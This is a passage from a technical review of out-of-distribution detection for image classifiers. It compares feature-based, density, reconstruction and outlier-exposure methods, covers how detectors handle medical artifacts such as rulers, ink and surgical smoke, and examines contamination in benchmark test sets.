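Both methods can work only if foreign images produce different features from familiar ones, but training doesn't require the classifier to learn features that separate the two. The cat-and-dog classifier described earlier can confidently label an airplane because the information that distinguishes an airplane from a cat or dog may never reach its last layers. Li and colleagues demonstrated this problem with a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which was 95% accurate on those classes. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

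To estimate the error that no detector could remove, they collected features from valid and foreign images and trained a linear classifier to tell them apart. They call this classifier the oracle because it learns from labeled foreign examples, which a real detector doesn't have. They count the images it can't separate as irreducible error. On ImageNet-OOD, a hard collection of classes that ImageNet lacks, this error was more than 5% even with features from the largest network they tested.

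"Irreducible" is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss a difference that a curved boundary would catch, and the features came from a single layer. The oracle is better evidence that ordinary detectors miss information the features contain, since they do much worse than it does with the same features. That information often lies in a few directions among hundreds, and nobody can tell which ones matter without foreign examples. Reducing the features to a smaller set of directions, chosen using the foreign images, raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped to detect ImageNet-OOD made two other collections harder to detect.

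Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, independently measured the same gap in 19 settings, using seven datasets of documents, text and photographs. Balachandran switched off parts of the network and recorded how each input's features changed. A linear classifier trained on these records, with labeled foreign examples, reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00. No detector without foreign examples closed the gap. When the foreign inputs were newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the classifier scored 0.88, while the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

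Part of the explanation is that dividing by normal variation gives less weight to the directions in which valid inputs vary most, and a foreign input may differ in just those directions. In line with this, Li and colleagues found that gradually removing this correction, until every direction counted equally, steadily improved detection of ImageNet-OOD.

How well a detector works depends on how close the foreign inputs are to the training data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) examines networks trained on images of a single kind. A Mahalanobis detector that used a separate "teacher" network had an FPR95 of 1.09% for images of other kinds and 81.21% for new classes of the same kind. This is a problem for pathology, because a scrap of prostate on a placenta slide went through the same stain and scanner as the placenta, which makes it more like a new class of the same kind.

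### Earlier layers and parts of objects

Information that is missing from the last layers may still exist earlier in the network. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, look for it with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a layer's output as a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which the original output can be rebuilt. Each nonzero entry ideally stands for one recognizable concept. For every layer $l$ in a chosen set $L$, the method compares the new input's list $z_l$ with the average list $\mu_{\hat c,l}$ for training images of the predicted class, then averages over the layers:

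$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \frac{z_l \cdot \mu_{\hat c,l}}{\lVert z_l\rVert\,\lVert \mu_{\hat c,l}\rVert}$$

Each term is 1 if the two lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have no active entries in common.

On a vision transformer (ViT), a common type of image network, the new method's average FPR95 over eight foreign collections was 26.4%, against 35.2% for Mahalanobis distance and 90.5% for energy, which is a weak baseline on this network. Three of the collections are easy because they contain handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing and COVID-19 scans, none of which look much like ImageNet. Without those three, the averages rise to 39% for the new method and 45% for Mahalanobis distance. On SSB-Hard, whose classes closely resemble ImageNet's, the new method accepted 83.8% of foreign images.

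Using earlier layers improved the method on every collection, but the best layer varied. Close-up photographs of textures stood out most in early layers, and images from the near-OOD collection NINCO stood out most in the last one. So the oracle test understates what a network retains, but it is still hard to know in advance which layer to check.

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) breaks objects into parts instead. A language model lists the visible parts of each known class, such as the body and handle of a basket, and a model trained on captioned pictures finds them in the image. One score measures whether each part looks right, which flags a bucket whose body has the wrong texture for a basket. A second score measures whether the parts fit together, which flags a cup whose handle is in the wrong place for a basket. The detector adds the two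 scores, with a weight on the second. On a benchmark of bird species, it reduced the false positive rate by about 55%.

This avoids the critique because the detector relies on a second model with much broader training, rather than on what the classifier learned. The method also needs objects that, like birds, have nameable parts in a predictable arrangement, which a patch of tissue mostly lacks.

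### Modeling the images themselves

Density models seem to offer a more principled solution. They learn the distribution $p(x)$ of the training images and reject any image with a low value of

$$s(x) = \log p(x)$$

Li and colleagues show the problem with this using inputs that are single numbers. Valid inputs follow a normal distribution centered at 0, and foreign inputs follow one centered at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the valid inputs is also centered at 0, so its score falls with distance from 0 in either direction. A valid input of −1.5 scores lower than a foreign input of 1.2. Over all pairs of one valid and one foreign input, the AUROC is 0.855.

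A bad model, centered at −3, where there are hardly any data, makes a better detector even though it describes the valid inputs less well. Its score falls steadily from left to right over almost the whole range, so it correctly ranks −1.5 above 1.2. Its AUROC is 0.921, the highest any score can reach on this task.

The bad model wins only because the foreign inputs are on the right. If they were centered at −2 instead, its AUROC would be about 0.08, while the accurate model would still get 0.855. The example doesn't show that bad density models are good detectors in general. It shows that the best score depends on the ratio

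$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{foreign})}{p(x \mid \text{valid})}$$

and that a density model supplies only the bottom half. Someone who knows nothing about the foreign inputs could reasonably prefer the accurate model, which does fairly well on either side.

Density also depends on details that are irrelevant to whether an input is foreign. Suppose the training images show equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 of cat. A model that captures each breed's frequency will assign a typical dog a hundredth of the density of a typical cat, so a threshold on density would reject dogs first.

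Some researchers use typicality instead of density, meaning they check whether an input resembles a usual draw from the distribution. For 10,000 independent standard normal numbers, density is highest at the point where all of them are 0, but actual draws lie at a distance of about 100 from that point and practically never near it. The all-zero point is therefore extremely unusual in its distance from the origin, but it looks completely normal if the test uses the average of the 10,000 numbers, which is close to 0 for nearly every draw. The tester has to choose which property to use, and that choice again depends on what the foreign inputs are like.

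Reconstruction methods avoid estimating a density. They compress the input, rebuild it, and treat a large error as a sign of foreignness:

$$s(x) = -\lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2$$

Here $E$ compresses the image and $D$ rebuilds it. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a detector based on reconstruction quality, which beat softmax confidence on some tasks but not all. But a good enough network can rebuild things it has never seen. Li and colleagues added noise to photographs of textures and had a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, restore them. The model had trained only on ImageNet, yet it often restored the textures accurately, and its reconstruction error was useless for detecting them. The error worked reasonably well for detecting photographs of plants and animals.

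*SCOPED* (Barkley and Culbertson, 2025) combines the steepness and curvature of a diffusion model's log density at the input. Its detector needs about a tenth as many runs of the model as earlier diffusion detectors and is nearly as accurate as the best of them. This reduces the computation needed, but a comparison with other diffusion detectors doesn't answer the objection to the approach.

### Training on foreign examples

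If the missing ingredient is knowledge of the foreign inputs, developers can supply some. Outlier exposure adds a collection of foreign images to the training data and teaches the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the classes when it sees them. The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{valid}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{foreign}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big]$$

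The first part is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The second penalizes any difference between the model's predictions on foreign images and the uniform distribution $u$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this penalty.

Training with foreign examples can improve detection greatly. Liu and colleagues briefly retrained their CIFAR-10 classifier with a huge, varied set of web images as the foreign examples. Outlier exposure reduced the average FPR95 of softmax confidence from 51% to 8.5%. A variant that trains the energy directly, pushing it below one limit for valid images and above another for foreign ones, reduced the average FPR95 of the energy score from 33% to 3.3%. No method they tested without foreign examples came close. However, such a broad web collection probably contained images similar to many in the test sets, so the test inputs were not wholly unknown.

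Li and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network normally and another with outlier exposure. The second detected most new classes better, but not handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the foreign examples used in its training. On known classes under covariate shift, with blurred, noisy or differently sourced photographs, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10%. It had trained the network to make less confident predictions on unfamiliar-looking images, including ones the network could otherwise have labeled correctly.

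It also became less accurate on ordinary images, whereas Liu and colleagues report similar accuracy before and after training. The training methods differ enough to explain this. The first network was trained for 100 rounds with a weight of 0.5 on the part of the loss computed from foreign inputs, while Liu and colleagues retrained a finished network for 10 rounds with a weight of 0.1. The drop in accuracy probably varies with the training method, so a developer should measure it on shifted images as well as clean ones.

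A more direct method is to add a reject class, an extra "other" label, though Bendale and Boult consider this incomplete. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues conclude that the training examples of "other" must resemble the foreign inputs that will arrive, which nobody can ensure in a field like autonomous driving.

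*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey of detectors, also reports that detectors trained on labeled foreign data tend to do better than those trained without it, but they need complete and accurate examples.

A pathology laboratory can anticipate foreign inputs much better than the developers of a self-driving car can, because it knows which organs it processes, and floaters (stray tissue from other specimens) come mostly from those organs. It could train a reject class on patches of prostate, bladder, bowel and other organs, and remove any flagged patches before the placenta model assigns them attention. The detector should be tested on tissues and artifacts left out of that training, because a good score on familiar ones wouldn't show that it can detect new ones.

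### What larger models add

Training on larger and more varied collections helps every family, as Li and colleagues say. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of maximum softmax probability fell from 83% for a small network, ResNet-18, to 56% for the largest, a vision transformer pretrained on images from across the internet. Using the highest raw score instead of the highest probability lowered the largest network's FPR95 to 45%. That is a big improvement, but the detector still accepts nearly half of the foreign images.

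Some of the improvement comes from overlap with the pretraining data. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, and networks pretrained on that collection were markedly better at detecting them because they had already learned features for those classes. This is useful when developers can pretrain on the kinds of input that might turn up by mistake, but it is little evidence of how well a network would detect kinds of input that nobody has collected.

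A network's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well it supports detection of foreign inputs. Across 54 networks, Li and colleagues found that detection of ImageNet-OOD improved as ImageNet accuracy rose to about 75%, but varied widely among networks more accurate than that. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports a cleaner comparison of 56 networks that share the ResNet-50 design and differ only in their training. More accurate networks did not reliably give better detection when results were averaged over 21 detectors and eight foreign datasets.

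### Foreign inputs or wrong answers?

All of these studies assume that a detector should reject foreign inputs. Guérin and colleagues would rather reject whatever the model gets wrong. They asked how safe a perfect detector of foreign inputs would make a classifier, and simulated one using their knowledge of which test images were foreign. When the foreign images showed new classes, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, all of them on ordinary images. It missed a larger share when the foreign images were altered versions of known classes.

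Foreign images were plentiful in those tests. In use they may be rare, and then even a perfect detector of foreign inputs would catch only a small share of the classifier's errors. Suppose 10 of 1,000 inputs show unknown objects, and the classifier is 93.7% accurate on the other 990, as the tested classifier was on CIFAR-10. It would mislabel about 62 valid images and all 10 unknown objects. The perfect detector would catch only those 10, or about 14% of the 72 errors.

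A detector can also reject too many inputs. When the researchers brightened the CIFAR-10 images by a factor of 2, accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. Rejecting all the images at that brightness would discard four correct answers for each error it prevented. At a factor of 4, accuracy was 38%, and rejecting all the images would be much easier to defend.

Jaeger and colleagues propose a measure that counts both kinds of mistake. They rank the answers by the detector's score and accept the top one, then the top two, and so on. The measure is the error rate among the accepted answers, averaged over all these cut-offs. If four answers, from highest score to lowest, are right, right, wrong and right, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average is 0.146. If the wrong answer has the lowest score, the average is 0.063. Lower is better, and rejecting a foreign input that the classifier labels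 correctly does not improve the result.

By this measure, no method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of conditions. For a vision transformer tested on lymph-node slides from hospitals outside the training data, the average error rate was 0.063 with softmax confidence and 0.095 with Mahalanobis distance. Mahalanobis distance did better mainly when the inputs were clearly foreign. For a house-number classifier that also received everyday photographs, the error rate was 0.049 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.053 with softmax confidence.

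Several other papers reach compatible conclusions. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) found that OOD detectors are poorly suited to catching errors. *TrustLoRA* (2025) aims to accept correct answers under covariate shift and reject both wrong answers and unknown classes. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), researchers trained a detector to recognize questions from an unfamiliar source and used it to decide which of a program's answers to trust. They could accept only 14% of the program's answers while keeping the accepted ones 90% accurate, because the detector couldn't tell which unfamiliar questions the program would get right.

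This affects how to interpret one of the most striking results in the critique by Li and colleagues. They tested a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions, every confidence score had an FPR95 of at least 95%. SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model may well have answered many of those pairs correctly, and if it did, it was right to accept them. Li and colleagues acknowledge the general point and recommend that developers decide whether a system should cope with a shift or flag it, since training for one can harm the other.

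Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, try to build the distinction into the score, so that it responds only to shifts that affect the model. For a model output $f$ and a density $p$ of the training inputs, they compute

$$\mathcal{L}_p f(x) = \Delta f(x) + \nabla \log p(x) \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ measures how strongly the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly, $\Delta f$ is the sum of the output's second derivatives, and $\nabla \log p$ points toward more common inputs. The result averages zero over the training distribution.

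Suppose an input consists of two numbers, both with a standard normal distribution, and the model's output is the first number. Then $\Delta f = 0$ and the formula reduces to $-x_1$, so the input (3, 0) gets −3 and (0, 3) gets 0. A density model would score the two as equally unusual, but only (3, 0) changes the output. This is the behavior an evaluator wants for an artifact that the model ignores, such as a harmless pen mark in the margin.

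A score that is insensitive to the same features as the model can't be the only defense against unknown classes. If a cat-and-dog classifier is shown an airplane and is insensitive to the features that make the image an airplane, the score may stay near zero even though the classifier's answer is nonsense.

The same is true of plain confidence, even though it is good at flagging wrong answers. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) tested 16 methods that let a classifier decline to answer. They work well on ambiguous inputs near the boundary between two known classes. But when set to answer 99% of valid inputs, none declined every image from a different dataset. For classifiers of handwritten digits and house numbers, 11 of the 16 declined more than 99% of the foreign images, but only when set to decline 30% of valid ones as well.

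The two goals therefore agree for unknown classes. Under covariate shift they can conflict, so the evaluator should measure the model's accuracy before deciding what the detector should do. If a placenta model is right about 90 of every 100 slides from a new scanner, a detector that flags every slide from that scanner prevents 10 errors and discards 90 correct answers. A laboratory might accept that for a week while it checks the scanner, but probably not permanently.

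## How well do detectors catch real artifacts, and why do they miss some?

A photograph of a mole with a ruler beside it is ordinary except for the ruler, and the correct diagnosis is still one of the available answers. Such an image may be harder to detect than one that is foreign as a whole. Researchers usually measure this with a held-out artifact test:

1. Sort a collection into images with the artifact and images without it.
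2. Train the classifier on most of the clean images and set the rest aside.
3. Run the detector on the remaining clean images and on the images with the artifact, and measure how well its score separates the two groups.

This design guarantees that the artifact is new to the classifier. The two groups should be alike apart from the artifact, or the detector may get credit for picking up some other difference.

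### Rulers and annotations

Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, ran this test on two image collections. One had 1,403 skin photographs without a ruler and 250 with one, and the other had 552 breast ultrasound images without annotations and 228 with them. They trained two kinds of network on the clean images and tested 16 detectors.

Each detector has two AUROC scores. The first measures how well the detector separates clean images from images with the artifact. The second measures failure detection, which is the chance that the detector scores a correctly diagnosed image higher than a misdiagnosed one. The table compares softmax confidence with Mahalanobis distance, which uses the network's features.

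| Images and network | Softmax, artifacts | Softmax, wrong answers | Mahalanobis, artifacts | Mahalanobis, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 49.3% | 64.0% | 76.9% | 62.1% |
| Skin, VGG16 | 51.9% | 62.0% | 72.5% | 57.8% |
| Breast, ResNet18 | 55.8% | 66.3% | 77.1% | 52.7% |
| Breast, VGG16 | 52.4% | 62.4% | 72.5% | 52.2% |

Softmax confidence was little better than guessing at detecting the artifacts, and Mahalanobis distance was clearly better. Softmax confidence was better at detecting wrong answers, though the gap varied widely. The two methods were almost level on skin images with ResNet18, while Mahalanobis distance was close to guessing on the breast images.

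The skin result is easier to interpret than the breast result. Ordinary moles (nevi) make up 59% of the skin photographs both with and without a ruler, so the two groups have the same mix of diagnoses. In the breast collection, normal scans make up 23% of the clean images but only 3% of the annotated ones, so a detector could do better than guessing by responding to the diagnosis instead of the annotations.

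### Why an artifact can raise confidence

Softmax confidence can detect an artifact only if the artifact makes the classifier less confident. To check whether artifacts do this, Anthony and Kamnitsas made a counterfactual copy of each of the 478 images with artifacts. They covered each ruler or annotation with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and smoothed the edges. Comparing the pairs showed that an artifact can raise the classifier's confidence, sometimes to the level of an ordinary clean image.

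One of the two causes they suggest is that an artifact may happen to resemble a pattern, such as a certain arrangement of light and dark, that accompanied a diagnosis in the training data.

The other cause is that many networks are piecewise linear, so if an input moves far enough in one direction, each class score eventually changes at a constant rate. If two scores start equal and one rises by 1 more than the other at each step, the confidence is 73% after one step and 99% after five. This explains high confidence in inputs very far from the training data. A ruler changes only part of a photograph, so accidental resemblance seems the more likely cause here.

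Surgical smoke may have a similar effect. Gutbrod and colleagues trained a network to name the instrument in smoke-free frames from gallbladder operations, then tested it on smoky ones. Softmax confidence detected the smoky frames with an AUROC of 32%, meaning that a smoky frame usually got higher confidence than a clear one. The mix of instruments could partly explain this. The smoke comes from burning tissue, so smoky frames probably show the same few tools, which the network may find easy to recognize.

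The same network was also overconfident about instruments it had never been trained on. When it predicted "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on its own test images but 94% on images of robotic instruments operating on a pig's kidney.

### Right only because of the artifact

Failure detection rewards a detector for accepting correct answers, including those that the counterfactual pairs show to depend on an artifact. Suppose a classifier is right about 70 of 100 photographs with rulers, but gets 10 of those 70 wrong when someone removes the rulers. Failure detection rewards the detector for accepting all 70 answers, although 10 were right only because of the ruler.

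In these 10 answers, the ruler happened to push the system toward the correct diagnosis. The system had not learned this as a shortcut, because its training photographs contained no rulers. Rulers were also equally common across the two diagnoses in the skin collection, so a ruler gave no information about the mole. With other patients or another style of ruler, the same push could produce errors.

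When Anthony and Kamnitsas discarded predictions with low softmax confidence, accuracy on the rest improved, but images with artifacts were still about as common as before. For a larger share of those images, the prediction was correct only because of the artifact. Discarding predictions by Mahalanobis distance removed more of the images with artifacts, but could leave the remaining predictions less accurate than the original set.

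Some diagnoses may have changed because of the editing itself, which covering an equal area of plain skin would reveal.

Anthony and Kamnitsas propose using both kinds of detector, first Mahalanobis distance and then softmax confidence. The predictions that passed both were more accurate and less often influenced by artifacts, but there were fewer of them. If each detector accepted 75% of clean images and the two worked independently, the pair would accept only 56%. A stricter threshold on one detector would also discard more images, so a fair test would compare the pair with a single detector that discards just as many.

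### Red ink is easier to detect than black

Anthony and colleagues found that many detectors are better at catching red ink beside a reddish mole than black ink, even though black ink stands out more to a person. They call this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after an experiment in which many viewers who were counting passes between basketball players in white shirts failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit walk through the game. Later experiments found that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are watching.

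The researchers labeled 11,355 images by the color of the artifact and tested 40 detectors on seven benchmarks. For the main tests, they trained networks on 25,266 skin photographs without ink, rulers or color charts (colored patches placed beside the mole), then tested the detectors on photographs with ink or small charts. They called an artifact's color similar if its average red, green and blue values were close to those of a typical lesion. With Mahalanobis distance, AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink.

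Photographs with red ink might differ from those with black ink in other ways, such as the clinic they came from. To control for this, the researchers recolored the charts without changing their texture, making the similar ones black and the others the color of a lesion. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet18 network.

| Artifact | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Red ink | 69.8% | 77.0% |
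| Green, purple or black ink | 68.7% | 63.6% |
| Red, orange or yellow charts | 57.5% | 96.7% |
| The same charts, recolored black | 55.3% | 93.8% |
| Green, blue, black or gray charts | 55.4% | 95.4% |
| The same charts, recolored like a lesion | 61.7% | 96.1% |

Recoloring changed the scores in the expected direction, so color itself matters. For Mahalanobis distance, though, it moved AUROC by at most three points.

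The most convincing experiment changed the brightness of the feature the classifier was trained to recognize and kept the artifacts the same. The researchers first trained networks to recognize an enlarged heart, which is bright on an X-ray, and added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. With Mahalanobis distance as the detector, AUROC was on average 6.3% lower for dark squares than for bright ones. They then darkened the heart in every image and trained new networks. This time, AUROC was 4.3% lower for bright squares than for dark ones. If detection depended only on how unusual the squares looked, darkening the hearts should have made dark squares harder to detect, not easier.

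Across the skin benchmarks, AUROC averaged 7.1 points lower for dissimilar colors than for similar ones with feature-based detectors, and 1.5 points lower with confidence-based detectors. The 7.1-point average combines a drop of about 12 points on ink with one of about 2 points on charts. Only 22 photographs had red ink alone. The researchers found a highly significant difference between red and green ink across 25 trained networks, but they tested every network on the same photographs. The result would therefore probably hold for another network, but it is less certain to hold for another 22 photographs.

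The smaller drop for confidence-based detectors doesn't mean they are good at finding artifacts. Softmax confidence changed little between chart colors partly because it was near guessing on all of them. Although Mahalanobis distance did better on rulers, softmax confidence beat it on green, purple and black ink. Detecting these colors matters because purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9.

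All these figures are somewhat optimistic because, for each type of artifact, the researchers reported the best of the settings they tried, including the network layer the features came from. A hospital can't pick the best layer for an artifact it hasn't encountered. The choice of layer matters a great deal, and in some layers red ink was no easier to detect than purple or black.

The industrial benchmarks add little evidence. They contain only 16 metal nuts and 18 pills with ink. For the nuts, one table in the paper lists blue ink as closer to the metal's color, but the results treat black as closer.

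### Large shifts that count for little

Anthony and colleagues trace the effect to how detectors weigh different directions in the network's features. Mahalanobis distance measures a shift relative to the normal variation in its direction, so a large shift can add less to the distance than a small one. For example, a shift of 3 along a direction with a variance of 9 adds $3^2/9 = 1$ to the squared distance, while a shift of 1 along a direction with a variance of 0.25 adds $1^2/0.25 = 4$.

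If color varies widely among the training photographs, the directions that encode it will have high variance. Black ink could then move the features a long way and still add little to the distance.

The researchers tested this by splitting the features into uncorrelated directions and measuring how well each direction separated artifacts of similar and dissimilar colors. Directions with higher variance tended to separate them better, with a rank correlation of 0.47. This supports the explanation but leaves much of the pattern unexplained.

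Division by variance can't be the only cause. The nearest-neighbor detector doesn't divide by variance, yet its AUROC fell from 85.7% on red ink to 70.1% on the other colors. Deep SVDD, a separate network that doesn't use the classifier's features, showed a similar drop. Resemblance to what the classifier was trained to look for shouldn't affect Deep SVDD, so something else about the red-ink photographs may have made them easier to detect.

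### Two attempted remedies

The first remedy was color jitter, which randomly changes the brightness, contrast and saturation of training images. Anthony and colleagues judge it unreliable because it narrowed the gap between colors for some detectors and widened it for others. Heavy jitter also lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points.

Overall detection matters as well as the gap. Light jitter improved Mahalanobis distance's detection of red ink from 77.0% to 85.6% and of the other colors from 63.6% to 70.9%. The gap grew by about a point and the classifier lost only 0.1 points of accuracy, which a hospital would probably accept for better detection of both groups. With softmax confidence, the same jitter improved detection of the other colors but made red ink harder to detect.

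The second remedy removes the directions most sensitive to artifact color. If the columns of $U$ are those directions, the detector replaces the features $F$ with

$$F_{\perp} = (I - UU^{\top})F$$

The researchers chose five directions using the color charts, then tested the detector on ink. The performance of Mahalanobis distance rose from 63.6% to 75.8% on the dissimilar colors and stayed about the same on red. Encouragingly, directions found with one artifact helped detect another.

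The method's results depend on the number of directions removed and on the detector, though. Removing ten directions instead of five lowered AUROC to 53.7% on red ink and 59.4% on the other colors. XOOD-M, another feature-based detector, got worse on both groups even when only five were removed. The method also needs example artifacts in several colors, so the detector can no longer be built from clean images alone.

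### What other medical tests found

Several other studies also found that detecting foreign images and detecting wrong answers require different detectors. Oh, Falahkheirkhah and Bhargava (2024), in *Are We Ready for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Digital Pathology?*, left some tissue types out of training and tested whether detectors flagged them. They also added blur, color changes and artifacts to images of the known types. They credited a detector for flagging these altered images only when the classifier got them wrong.

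With one network trained on colorectal tissue, Mahalanobis distance detected new tissue types better than softmax confidence did, with an AUROC of 92.8% compared with 86.2%. Softmax confidence was better at detecting wrong answers on the damaged images. It scored 64% and Mahalanobis distance scored 38%, on a scale where 100% is a perfect ranking and 0% is a random one.

The ranking changed with an older network pretrained on everyday photographs, where softmax confidence also did better on new tissue types, by 84.7% to 76.5%. Oh and colleagues still suggest starting with both softmax confidence and ViM, which combines features with raw class scores. Together, the two detectors did about as well as an ensemble of four networks, or better.

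Researchers disagree about what a detector should flag. Oh and colleagues argue that flagging every damaged image penalizes a classifier that can handle the damage. Anthony and colleagues at Oxford reply that an artifact can hide the evidence for a diagnosis, and an answer that is then right by coincidence shouldn't be trusted. Counterfactual pairs, which show the same image with and without the artifact, can settle this for a given image. If the answer stays right when the artifact is removed, the classifier handled the artifact. If it becomes wrong, the original answer was right by luck, and a detector that accepted the image got credit it shouldn't have.

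The task a network learns also affects which shifts its detector can find. In the surgical videos, detectors had particular trouble with moderate smoke, which often covers only parts of the frame that contain no instrument. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that the network barely encodes those parts, and that smoke would affect a network trained to recognize organs more.

Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, tested how a network's training task affects detection in fetal ultrasound. They trained networks on one collection of images for four tasks, such as identifying the body part or the scanner, and built eight detectors on each. Detectors built on the scanner networks were best at catching images from other sites, including lower-quality ones from simpler scanners. Those built on the body-part networks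 were by far the best at catching views of the wrong body part from the original collection.

Wong and colleagues then used each detector to decide when to withhold the body-part classifier's answer. Detectors built on the body-part networks generally prevented more errors than those built on the scanner networks, even on images from the other sites.

Feature-based detectors do better overall on medical images, but their lead depends on the setup. Across the three benchmarks of Gutbrod and colleagues, ViM averaged 80.7% on near-OOD images, and softmax confidence averaged 53.2%. Gutbrod and colleagues also found that confidence-based detectors tend to do better on everyday photographs. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling* (2026), which also tested everyday photographs, found that detectors were close to guessing on small changes in appearance. Feature-based ones reached 85% to 87%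 on drastic changes, such as artworks in place of photographs.

*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 40 existing detectors on a lung cancer classifier. When a foundation model summarized each slide as a whole, Mahalanobis distance separated brain tumors from lung cancer with an AUROC of 94.9%, compared with 77.5% for softmax confidence. When the classifier instead combined patches by attention, the AUROC was 73.8% for Mahalanobis distance and 69.7% for softmax confidence. With attention, on slides with a visibly different kind of stain, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 54.9%, compared with 69.3% for softmax confidence.

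Kahya and colleagues tested slides that were entirely foreign. A scrap of brain tissue on a lung slide would contribute only a few patches, so a detector that scores the whole slide could easily miss it.

### Folds, blood and dead tissue

A pathology laboratory can also check each patch before the diagnostic model uses it. In *The APL Doesn't Fall Far From The Tree*, Agasi, Gourley and colleagues (2026) compared three such tools on 15 ovarian cancer slides that they had not used to train their own. Their tool finds unusual patches in unlabeled slides, groups them, and compares new patches with those groups. The second, described in *HistoART* (2025), learned from labeled examples of blur, folds, air bubbles and markings. Both had an AUROC of about 90%, while the third, the older GrandQC, had 66% to 67%.

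Those results are not directly comparable with the ones for rulers and ink, because the two better tools had learned from slides that contained artifacts. Agasi and colleagues also tried plain Mahalanobis distance without this step. Its AUROC ranged from 47% to 86% on the slides from one center and was 39% on slides from many centers, which is worse than guessing.

Performance also varies widely between artifacts, which the overall figures don't show. Agasi and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when most of the patches a tool ranks as suspicious are artifacts. Their tool scored 0.76 for blur but only 0.05 for folds and 0.04 for blood. Rare artifacts get lower scores on this measure, and random ranking would give 0.06 for blur and less than 0.01 for folds or blood. But *HistoART*'s tool scored 0.29 for folds and 0.25 for blood on the same slides, so rarity doesn't explain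 all of the difference between blur and the other two.

*HistoART*'s tool flagged healthy fat as an artifact, and the tool by Agasi and colleagues flagged necrosis, dead tissue that can be part of the disease. A laboratory that automatically removed every flagged patch could therefore remove some of the evidence for the diagnosis along with the artifacts.

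## Is the test set itself sound?

Every score for a detector depends on the test images being sorted correctly into valid and foreign. In the most popular tests, which use ImageNet's 1,000 classes of everyday photographs as the valid data, images were often sorted wrongly. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked 400 random images from each of eleven collections used as foreign data, looking for objects from the 1,000 valid classes. They found such objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, a collection of scenes, and in 57.0% of those from Species, a collection of wildlife photographs.

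Some of the supposedly foreign classes duplicate known ones. Places has a "hayfield" class, and ImageNet has a "hay" class. The largest group in Species is fungi, most of which belong in ImageNet's "mushroom" class. Other images show a known object by accident, such as an airplane in a picture of the sky, or a zebra under "striped" in a collection of textures. Comparing class names doesn't catch these images. Other researchers had already removed four overlapping classes from the texture collection, and about 20% of what remained was still valid.

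### How contamination penalizes better detectors

Let $p$ be the share of a "foreign" set that is really valid. If a detector accepts a share $a$ of those valid images and a share $e$ of the truly foreign ones, its measured error rate is

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,e$$

With $p$ at 0.57, as in Species, a perfect detector accepts all the valid images and none of the foreign ones, yet its measured error rate is 57%. A worse detector that accepts only half of the valid images and 20% of the foreign ones would have a measured error rate of 0.57 × 0.5 + 0.43 × 0.2, or 37%, so it would look much better than the perfect one.

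Real networks have shown a similar problem. A vision transformer confidently recognized a pole beside an empty desert road and some oranges behind a flying fox, a large bat, and the test counted both as errors. The older ResNet-50 mistook the bat for a squirrel monkey, but its confidence was so low that the detector rejected the image, which the test counted as correct. On the Species dataset, more than 85% of the images counted as errors for one strong detector contained a known object.

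The bat photograph also shows that the sorting rule is debatable. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as valid if a known object appears anywhere in it, though "orange" is an odd label for a picture of a bat. By the same rule, a placenta slide with a scrap of prostate is valid because it contains placenta. This rule suits a test of whether a classifier can ignore the scrap, but a laboratory that wants contaminated slides flagged would have to count them as foreign. The laboratory should choose its rule before sorting any images.

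### The cleaned replacements

To replace the contaminated sets, the same researchers built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image themselves, using a network's five best guesses as a reminder of the known classes, and removed any image in which an object from those classes was partly visible or might be present. They could include northern elephant seals because ImageNet's "sea lion" class doesn't cover them, but they excluded Sumatran orangutans because "orangutan" is an ImageNet class name.

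The best detector on NINCO, Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer, wrongly accepted 27.5% of images on average across the classes. It accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often labeled as sea lions, and 84% of the donuts, which the classifier confused with bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for each class.

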